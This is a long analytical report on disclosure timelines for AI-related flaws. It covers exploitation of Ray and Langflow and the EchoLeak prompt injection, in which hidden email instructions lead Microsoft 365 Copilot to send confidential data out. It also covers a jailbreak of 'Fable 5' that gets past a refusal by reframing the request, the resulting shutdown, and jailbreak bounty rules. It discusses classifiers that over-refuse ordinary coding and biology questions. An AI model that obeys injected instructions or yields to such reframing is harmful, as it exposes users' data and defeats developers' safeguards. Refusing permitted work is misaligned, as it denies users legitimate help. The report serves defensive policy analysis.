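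*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a further campaign against Ray, which Oligo found in early November 2025 and which may have been active since September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to spread from machine to machine within a cluster. They limited their cryptocurrency mining to about 60% of the processors to avoid notice, shut down rival miners, and apparently used a language model to write some of their code.

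Taking down the attackers' accounts slowed them for a few days at most. GitLab, which had been hosting their software, removed their account on November 5. By November 10 they had a new repository on GitHub. When that one came down on November 17, they opened another the same day.

Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand in the first investigation. Elsewhere they say over 200,000 and call it a tenfold increase, which would imply a starting count of about 20,000 rather than a few thousand. Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to record attacks. The count also comes from a different search service than the 315, so a ratio of the two would be misleading. Even so, Lumelsky and Elbaz saw active break-ins through a behaviour that Ray's developer had documented two years earlier. Oligo sells software that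 detects such attacks, but it reported specific accounts and dates that the hosting companies could check.

Anyscale eventually kept its promise. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) notes that users of Ray 2.52.0 and later can choose to require a token. The record, last modified on December 17, 2025, is still disputed.

### Langflow: from advisory to attack in 20 hours

Langflow lets people build AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Its servers often hold keys to AI services, cloud accounts and databases. Two flaws allowed anyone who could reach a server to run code on it without logging in. The developer fixed CVE-2025-3248 by adding a login check. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the later flaw was in a different function that was meant to work without a login.

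| | CVE-2025-3248 | CVE-2026-33017 |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | April 7, 2025 | March 17, 2026, 20:05 UTC |
| First reported attacks | by April 12 (5 days) | March 18, 16:04 UTC (20 hours) |
| Listing in CISA's catalogue | May 5 (28 days) | March 25 (8 days) |

For the 2025 flaw, the public notice is the CVE record, and the attack date is when the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects data from volunteers' sensors, reported attempts to exploit it. The times for the 2026 flaw come from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), except the catalogue listing, which SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* dates to March 25. Because the two attack dates come from different sensors, the fall from five days to 20 hours is only a rough comparison.

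Sysdig, a cloud security company, ran vulnerable copies of Langflow on several cloud providers as honeypots to record attacks. It found no public exploit code at the time of the first attack, and concluded that the attackers had built their exploit from the advisory, which named the vulnerable function and described how code got in. CERT/CC's advice against teasing addresses this risk, although an official advisory does have to tell operators what to block.

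The first visitors only ran a harmless command to see whether the attack worked. Their requests carried the name of a common scanning tool, and four internet addresses sent identical code, so Sysdig thinks one operator was probably behind them. Some of that traffic could have come from researchers. A few hours later, visitors looked for password files and tried to install further software, which is hard to explain innocently. At 20:55 on March 18, just under 25 hours after the advisory, one began copying the server's stored settings, which normally include passwords and keys. Sysdig recorded six addresses in 48 hours, but two of the more advanced ones sent data to the same server, so the six may have belonged to only two groups.

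Sysdig set up its honeypots within hours of the advisory, so they could not have recorded any earlier attacks. The 20 hours is therefore an upper limit on how long attacks took to begin. Decoys with no real company behind them also miss attackers who choose specific victims or recognise decoys. The honeypots counted attempts on decoys, which is weak evidence of how many real servers were compromised.

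CISA listed the flaw a week after the first recorded attack and six days after Sysdig published. That is quick for a government catalogue that requires evidence of exploitation, but a company that waited for the listing before starting emergency patching would have left its servers exposed to known attacks for a week.

It might then have installed the wrong version. On March 26, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the software company JFrog, reported in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that release 1.8.2, which public sources described as fixed, was still exploitable. They confirmed this with a public exploit on both the standard package and the official container image. Version 1.9.0, which contained the fix, was not yet available. The researchers told the maintainers, who corrected GitHub's advisory, but OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* includes a link to release 1.8.2 labelled as a fix.

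So a check that required one researcher's working exploit and two installations would have prevented a false all-clear. Verification includes testing the fix as well as the original report, and testing the fix need not delay the warning. The advisory could have gone out on March 17 with advice to cut off access to the vulnerable function, and a safe version could have been added once someone had tried and failed to exploit it. A company that had already closed its ticket for CVE-2026-33017 after installing 1.8.2 would also need a new alert, since it could easily miss a correction to the existing record.

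### Microsoft 365 Copilot: five months in private

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found a flaw it called EchoLeak, which let an outsider extract confidential information by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could read the email, follow the instructions and send the information out. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

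Aim Labs reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies went public on June 11, when the flaw received the number CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated it critical, said that customers did not need to do anything, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Fortune reported that Microsoft had tried a fix in April and then found further problems. Aim's chief technology officer told the magazine that five months was a long time for such a fix, and said it took that long partly because the flaw was new and Microsoft had to find the right teams to handle it.

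The silence gave Copilot customers two important protections that users of Ray and Langflow lacked. Attackers never had a public description of a flaw they could still exploit, and no company was left exposed by an administrator's delay in installing a patch.

Warning customers privately would also have been difficult. If Microsoft had told 5,000 of them, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak would have been over 99%.

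Customers lost the chance to make their own decision about the risk. Had a law firm or a hospital known that Copilot could be turned against it, it might have stopped the assistant from reading outside email for a few months, with little disruption. Customers could also lose evidence. A company that keeps its email and activity logs for 90 days could search back only to March 13 when it heard of the flaw on June 11. For January and February, it had to rely on the statement of Microsoft, which was the source of the flaw and the only party with a full view of the service.

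A narrower warning might have avoided some of this. In February, Microsoft could have publicly advised customers handling sensitive data to consider excluding outside email from Copilot, without mentioning any flaw. This is ordinary security advice and would have revealed little to attackers. Microsoft could also have asked customers to keep their logs for longer. Neither step required a finished fix. But such general advice is easy to ignore, and a sudden recommendation about one feature might have prompted researchers and criminals to examine it.

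The case for silence also weakens with time. Other people had five months to find the same flaw, and prompt injection, the general method of hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads, was already well known. Microsoft found no exploitation, which suggests that the silence did no harm, but this doesn't show that the risk was worth taking, because a careful attacker might have left few traces.

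Under the CVE Program's current rules, assigners should number and publish a flaw in a hosted service if it could cause significant harm or requires other parties to assess their risk. Customers have no version to install, but the CVE record gives them a date range and a description to investigate, even if the repair is finished.

### How long the public databases take

The CVE Program now sets short deadlines for assigning CVE numbers and publishing the records. For a flaw that is already public, the organisation with the best claim to assign the number, often the developer, has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or doesn't respond, a supervising organisation must decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, have someone else assign a number within another 72 hours. A public flaw could therefore go almost a week without a number even if everyone follows the rules. Once an assigner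 makes a number public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

No such deadline applies to a flaw that is still private. The Ray number was reserved on November 13, 2023, 77 days after Bishop Fox contacted Anyscale, and the record appeared 15 days later. The wait for a number did little harm in itself, because defenders can't use a number for a flaw they haven't heard of. It was more dangerous that Protect AI's exploit was public for 12 days before the record was.

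Waiting for a CVE number did not delay Langflow's defenders. The scanning requests that reached Sysdig's honeypots 20 hours after the advisory already had CVE-2026-33017 in their labels, and attackers were using the number before most defenders had acted on it.

A bare CVE record can be hard for software to use. Whoever assigned the Ray flaw's CVE number entered "n/a" in the fields for developer, product and version and put those facts in the description, where a scanner that checks only the fields will miss them. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has traditionally solved this problem by adding standard product names, a severity score and the type of weakness. CISA adds some of the same details.

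NVD published its entry on Ray at 08:15 UTC on November 28, 2023, and GitHub had copied the record into an unreviewed advisory 75 minutes later. Assessing the record took much longer.

| What happened to the Ray record | Date | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|
| NVD and GitHub copied it | November 28, 2023 | 0 |
| CISA assessed exploitation | March 29, 2024 | 122 |
| VulnCheck listed it as exploited | August 24, 2024 | 270 |
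| GitHub reviewed its advisory | September 30, 2025 | 672 |
| The CVE record was last updated | December 17, 2025 | 750 |

Red Hat's *Bug 2387122 (CVE-2023-48022)* (2025) has an entry dated August 7, 2025, more than 20 months after the CVE was published. But an automatic import created the entry, so Red Hat may have known of the flaw long before then.

The added analysis was also sometimes wrong. CISA's March 2024 assessment lists exploitation as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept exists, although Oligo had just reported live attacks. The CVE Program still publishes that value. CISA also assigned the missing login the wrong weakness type, which belongs to another Ray flaw. Bishop Fox had swapped the two flaws' numbers in its first report and corrected them within a week. CISA's error seems to come from that mistake, though CISA added the wrong type months after the correction.

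NVD fell behind in early 2024, and many records waited months for analysis. In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the database, stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now prioritises flaws that are listed in CISA's exploited catalogue, affect software the federal government uses, or affect software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. It aims to analyse those in CISA's catalogue within one business day. It still lists other flaws, but analyses them only if it chooses to or someone asks.

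This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it delays analysis of the flaws that attackers exploit fastest. If the Langflow flaw had qualified only through CISA's catalogue, analysis under the new policy would have started on March 25, a week after the first recorded attack. The Ray flaw would not have qualified that way while CISA left it out. AI tools are also easy to leave off lists of important software, because data scientists often install them as Python packages without telling the security team, as Field Effect points out for Ray.

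Companies that run such tools can avoid most of the wait by subscribing to the developers' advisories and keeping a list of where the tools are installed. A scanner that relies on NVD may eventually find the same servers. The Langflow advisory that attackers used was available to operators at the same time, and an operator who read it that evening could have closed the vulnerable function before the first recorded attack.

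## The Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

In June 2026, a jailbreak report about Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, reached both Anthropic and the US government. About a day after hearing of it, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to take the model offline until July 1. Operators who read the Langflow advisory could protect their servers the same evening, but customers of a hosted AI model have nothing to patch, so a jailbreak report has to reach the developer or someone who can make the developer act.

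People who read the report largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about how much this would help an attacker. The government acted before anyone had settled that question.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous uses. The classifiers mattered because, by Anthropic's description, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

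Researchers at Amazon got past some of Fable's safeguards within two days. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to two people familiar with Amazon, who added that Jassy was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. The government may have helped prompt the warning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

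At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. It is unclear how much evidence these calls added. CNAS describes reports that researchers at several companies had jailbroken the model, which would make the calls separate evidence, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If the other companies were only passing on Amazon's finding, their calls added little to Amazon's.

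| Date in 2026 (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Thursday, June 11 | Jassy tells White House officials and Bessent about the jailbreak |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies call officials |
| Friday, June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
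| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control letter reaches Anthropic |
| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| Friday, June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| Tuesday, June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| Wednesday, July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as an export, even within the United States, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and it switched both models off for everyone.

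The order was a strange response to a jailbreak. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 and the bypass. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users already faced fewer safeguards and so had little to gain from bypassing Fable's.

That scope makes more sense if officials were also worried about who had access. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source as saying that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan instead describes the same outlet as reporting a suspicion that such a group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. That would have been far more urgent, but no evidence for either version is public, and Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access in these talks. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report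 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Some officials may therefore have read Amazon's finding as proof of something they already believed.

### Where the accounts conflict

It is uncertain when Anthropic learned of the finding. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly notified the company, and ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, but neither gives a date. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, says the company had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, writes in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm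 US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic had recently shared the paper with her privately and that nobody had expected the order.

These accounts are compatible if Amazon gave Anthropic the paper while the government described the problem only by phone. Anthropic says the government's evidence was verbal and that the letter gave no specifics. If so, the company may have had to guess which finding the officials meant. Even if Amazon reported the flaw immediately, Anthropic had at most two days before the government knew, compared with the 45 days CERT/CC normally allows.

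The two sides also disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. about a "national security threat", with a 90-minute deadline and no further details. The source said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the case with officials only after they had said they would impose the controls. According to Nolan's summary, Politico reported that Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow, and that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

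David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be sincere, because Amodei could have refused to withdraw the model but been willing to work on the classifiers. An official who considered the danger immediate would probably have taken that as a refusal.

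At least one outside party checked Amazon's finding before the order. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House had the NSA examine it, and that the agency concluded that Fable's guardrails could fail in the way described. If so, the government reproduced the flaw in only about a day. But reproducing a bypass doesn't show whether the output is dangerous, which was the point in dispute.

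### What Amazon's researchers had found

The researchers tested the models on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the work differently. They turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. In one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability.

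Anthropic first described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known. The planted ones were new, so the models could not have memorised them, although planted bugs are often simple. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that the report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs. He considered this "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", according to GeekWire.

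Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It named eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. An attacker therefore did not need to jailbreak Fable 5 to get this output.

This comparison is good evidence that the demonstration was harmless, even though Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, because anyone with the paper and access to the other models could repeat it. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers had tried it on code where weaker models also succeed. Their results therefore give only a lower bound on what the technique could extract from Fable 5. A better test would check whether a jailbroken Fable 5 can find vulnerabilities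 that otherwise only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the results it published are for the easier tasks.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested both the launch version of Fable's safeguards and the changed version. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That suggests CAISI did not think Amazon had found a general weakness. But CAISI was judging the safeguards as a whole, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious flaw.

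### The new classifier

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases Fable 5 may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. Monitoring should catch some people who try the same thing 69 times. The 1% figure applies only to the technique in the report, and a variant might succeed more often.

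Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Even a low rate could affect many people. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a real attempt to use the technique, and the classifier blocks 99% of those attempts along with one in 1,000 harmless requests. It would block about 100 harmless requests for each real attempt.

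Moussouris had predicted this drawback. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos and so have to use the restricted model. The answers from Opus 4.8 make the drawback less serious, since it could find all the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. But blocking Fable 5 from finding those vulnerabilities also did little to stop attackers, because they could use Opus 4.8 too.

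*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after July 1 that coding had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions. The complaints do not measure how often the new classifier is wrong, and the biology refusals probably had a different cause, since that classifier targets security work.

### Two readings of the response

The officials' case starts with Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, then release Fable 5 on the assurance that safeguards would contain them. Two days after the release, a company with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, and so with a strong reason to avoid damaging it, reported a way past those safeguards. An official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with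 the government's thinking said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the report as isolated.

This argument has some merit. Anthropic was judging the severity of a flaw in its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public, and officials had no agreed standard for checking its assessment. A developer that believes a finding is minor will sometimes be wrong. A short pause for someone else to check the finding would have done much less harm than what followed.

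Anthropic replied that it had always said some jailbreaks would succeed. It had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection, and says it had explicit approval. Before the launch, its own staff and outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no current model can provide.

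Moussouris denied that the report showed a bypass at all. She thought the model had done ordinary defensive work, and that removing this ability would make it worse at repairing software. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter is weaker evidence about Amazon's paper than the number of names suggests because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read the paper. But they knew from daily use what other models could do, which was the more important part of comparing those models with Fable 5.

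Moussouris is right that the output was ordinary, but the claim that there was no bypass is harder to accept. Fable 5 refused the task and then did it when the researchers asked differently, so its safeguards did not work as Anthropic intended. Anthropic calls the finding a borderline case, inside the safety margin of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. It was a real flaw of very low severity.

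### What a few days of checking would have changed

The missing check was a small one, giving the same code to several other models to see whether they found the same bugs. Anthropic had done a version of this by Friday night, when it named GPT-5.5 as one model that could match the results. The Commerce Department issued the order, and its own CAISI could probably have repeated the comparison over the weekend.

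A result like Anthropic's would have removed the main public reason for the order, but it might not have prevented the order, given the suspicions about China and the NSA's earlier campaign. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about its motives. Sacks denied that earlier disputes played any part. A test result would at least have made it easier to tell whether the disagreement was technical or political.

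Waiting could have been dangerous if the technique had given the public the full abilities of Mythos 5. Attackers could have used those three days to collect unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, and they would have kept them even if the model was then switched off. Other people might also have improved the technique quickly. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

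The earlier formula for sharing a report before checking it also applies to a shutdown. Here p is the chance that the technique gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, since the model had clearly produced the output. Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes three days and each day offline costs Anthropic and its users $20 million, or $360 million for an 18-day suspension. The table shows how high p must be to justify shutting the model down before checking the report. Harm means harm beyond the value of the lost service, and the calculation ignores leaks.

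| Daily harm from a serious jailbreak | Threshold if a false alarm lasts 18 days | Threshold if it ends after the 3-day check |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| $1 billion | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Officials who feared the worst could reasonably have acted on a small probability of serious danger. But in the $1 billion case, the probability needed to justify a shutdown is about five times lower if officials can lift the shutdown as soon as a check clears the model. The June order did not provide for this. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, and by Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. A three-day suspension that lapsed unless testers confirmed a serious danger would have given nearly the same protection at about a sixth of the cost.

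Anthropic also had milder options. It might have sent all requests about software flaws to older models for a weekend, as Fable 5 already did with some sensitive requests. This would have annoyed programmers but left other users' service unchanged. It is uncertain whether Anthropic could have arranged this within 90 minutes or whether officials would have accepted it.

Another option was to check whether anyone was already using Amazon's technique against the model. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. On June 12 the model had been public for three days, so the company should still have had nearly all of its traffic to search. If the search had found no sign of the technique, a few days of testing would have been much safer. Evidence that a suspicious account was using it would have justified the shutdown better than anything in Amazon's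 report. Anthropic mentioned the retained data in its statement that night but did not say whether it had searched the data.

### A draft scale for severity

In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The company that reported the jailbreak was therefore helping to set the criteria for judging future ones. The partners also want a standard definition of a universal jailbreak, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

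The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level. The right-hand column below is an estimate for Amazon's finding, based on public descriptions.

| Axis | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, on Anthropic's tests |
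| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | Above zero, since it worked on several programs |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack | Probably low, since it took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Zero while confidential, high once public |

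If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Raters may never go below it, but they may go higher, for instance if the model has produced a new critical vulnerability in widely used software or if several jailbreaks are worse in combination. This prevents a developer from explaining away an embarrassing score after computing it, though the developer could still score the axes leniently.

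A jailbreak's discoverability can change within hours. Anthropic described the technique in one sentence of its June 12 statement, and Moussouris soon published more detail. Both did so because they thought it was harmless, and Fable 5 was offline by then. With a more serious jailbreak, a public argument about its severity could reveal the method to attackers.

Because of the first axis, the rating in Anthropic's Log4Shell example falls to CJS-0 once every scanner can find the flaw. For the same reason, Amazon's finding would have scored higher if it had come before GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and the other models that could match it.

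This makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since removing it achieves little if attackers can switch to another. It works less well for judging the danger from all models together. Suppose two developers release equally capable models, and the same jailbreak works on both. Each can cite the other's model as an existing tool and score the jailbreak of its own model at zero, even if both models now help criminals do something that was impossible a month earlier. The draft would need a rule for this, such as comparing a jailbroken model only with what other models do when their safeguards hold.

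The zero rule also requires a fair test of what the technique can do. A rater who looks only at the finder's demonstration may give a zero because the finder chose easy examples. Finders often do this for good reasons, such as to avoid producing anything dangerous.

CNAS proposed a different set of four axes a few days before Anthropic proposed its own. Like Anthropic's, they cover how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the output is and how many people can reproduce it. The fourth axis, depth, is whether the jailbreak lasts beyond a single exchange into longer conversations and agentic work. Anthropic's draft doesn't score this separately, although a model that stays jailbroken through a long task can do much more of an attacker's work. CNAS also proposes that government agencies do the rating, which would remove the developer's conflict of interest.

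Amodei essentially argued to officials that the capability gain was zero, and they rejected the argument. With a published scale, both sides would have known which test to run, which would have helped considerably with a 90-minute deadline on a Friday afternoon. They would still have needed a tester whom both trusted. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft scale with CVSS, the scoring system for ordinary software vulnerabilities.

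### The reporting channel since July

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a bounty platform, where security researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It promised that a team would watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity".

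That last condition is questionable, because attacks in progress are the clearest case for acting before a check is complete. Confirmation might take only minutes when a bank is already failing. But if it requires scoring four axes and discussing the result with partners, Anthropic should first take some easily reversible step, such as widening the safety margin.

The channel should help outside researchers most. Amazon could get both Anthropic and the Treasury to listen, while an independent finder may get only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper did from SpaceXAI. Round-the-clock monitoring would probably have made little difference to Amazon's report, which Anthropic seems to have had already. Anthropic's commitments on handling jailbreaks are more relevant to that case. It promised to investigate significant ones quickly, notify the government itself and hand over its new safeguards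 for independent testing. It also agreed to join the vulnerability clearinghouse planned under a June 2026 executive order. Officials would then be more likely to receive the developer's evidence when they learn of a jailbreak, and less likely to hear of it first from another company's chief executive.

In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the severity scale on its page as an early draft. The company had apparently not published a revised version or any figures on how many jailbreaks people had reported through HackerOne, how many were real, or how long each took to check. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether the new channel is faster than the old one.

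## One jailbreak, several developers: who gets told, and how late

Amazon's June report concerned one company's model, but many jailbreaks work on models from several companies, so the finder has several developers to warn. Around the end of June 2026, the security company LayerX disclosed a trick that worked on AI web browsers including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. An attacker could get a browser to try to hack a website by getting its model to treat the interaction as a game. LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem, according to Knight (2026) in the WIRED article *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*.

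Finding a powerful jailbreak doesn't always take rare skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques.

If several models are about equally capable, an attacker can use whichever one still has the flaw. A shared jailbreak therefore remains usable until the last developer fixes it.

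### Four developers and four procedures

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets instructions for a biological weapon out of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The table shows where the researcher could send it in August 2026.

| Developer | Route | What the finder faces |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private bounty, up to $35,000 | An application and a non-disclosure agreement |
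| OpenAI | Private bounty, up to $50,000 | An application and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No promise of any action |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | An automated reply, in Barton-Cooper's experience |

Someone who finds a working jailbreak may have to wait for a developer to accept their application before they can submit the jailbreak. In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic promises only to review applications on a rolling basis. OpenAI used to run its biological bounties as short campaigns. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from April 23 to June 22 and offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got the model to answer all five test questions. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the reward. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked developers to replace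 short windows with year-round programmes. By then both companies had year-round programmes for biology, though only for approved applicants.

OpenAI also launched a public safety bounty on March 25 (OpenAI, 2026), but it excludes jailbreaks. The company gives the example of a prompt that makes a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. An open bounty would probably attract many such reports. OpenAI may still consider a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix.

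Google's rules are less clear. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, announced a reward programme for flaws in Google's AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, while Longpre and colleagues write that it accepts three of Google's four categories of prompt attack. Both sources report that it excludes ordinary jailbreaks.

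Google encourages people to report jailbreaks through its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or complain that it is unlawful. Users get no acknowledgement of a thumbs-down, and neither route has a place to describe the jailbreak method. This fits Google's view that jailbreaks need long-term work, since thousands of marked responses could help train a later model, but it doesn't suit someone with one method that works today on thousands of questions.

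### What a finder may tell other developers

If the finder reports to Anthropic first, the non-disclosure agreement may prevent them from warning anyone else. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without its consent, "even resolved ones". Read literally, this would stop the finder from submitting the same jailbreak to OpenAI's bounty, although that programme is also confidential and its own agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

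Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position on cross-developer reports ambiguous. The finder could ask Anthropic for consent, but the published terms set no deadline for an answer. A cautious finder might tell nobody else and so lose the chance of a reward from OpenAI.

Anthropic keeps much wider rights. It may indefinitely use, store, share or publish the data participants submit, for safety research and related purposes. That wording seems to let Anthropic warn OpenAI when the finder cannot.

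There are good reasons for some secrecy. If the finder posts a biological jailbreak on social media, every developer learns of it at once, but so does everyone who wants the instructions. A later fix cannot take back answers the model has already given. Even after one developer fixes a jailbreak, publishing the prompt could help attackers use it on another company's model or build a variant.

That last danger is also the best reason to tell the other company. Anthropic has a strong case for withholding the full prompt from the public after its own fix, but a much weaker case for withholding it from a developer whose model may still be vulnerable.

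Anthropic's other reporting rules are more open. Until May 2026, it had a separate policy for technical weaknesses in its computer systems. Under that policy, Anthropic (2026) asked people who found a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each of them, and promised never to restrict such reports. The bounty that replaced the policy still supports public disclosure if the finder agrees the timing with Anthropic. The HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets finders tell other affected developers. A finder's freedom to warn OpenAI therefore depends on which Anthropic programme they report to.

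Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber programme because of outside pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown, which would explain the timing. Biological instructions may also need more secrecy than most software bugs, but a private warning to another developer need not make the instructions public.

The proposal is a small change to agreements, which would still keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but would let finders notify governments and other affected developers and, after a fix or an agreed period, describe the work in general terms. Anthropic and OpenAI could make this change without waiting for a new institution. Each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak, but developers already handle jailbreaks of their own models, and finders could send the warning to a named security contact.

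Finders who reject the current terms have worse options, and many publish on X. Anthropic has warned that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on a black market. Commenters on the Hacker News forum complained that anyone who joins OpenAI's biological bounty has no recourse if the company rejects a submission.

### Different grades for the same jailbreak

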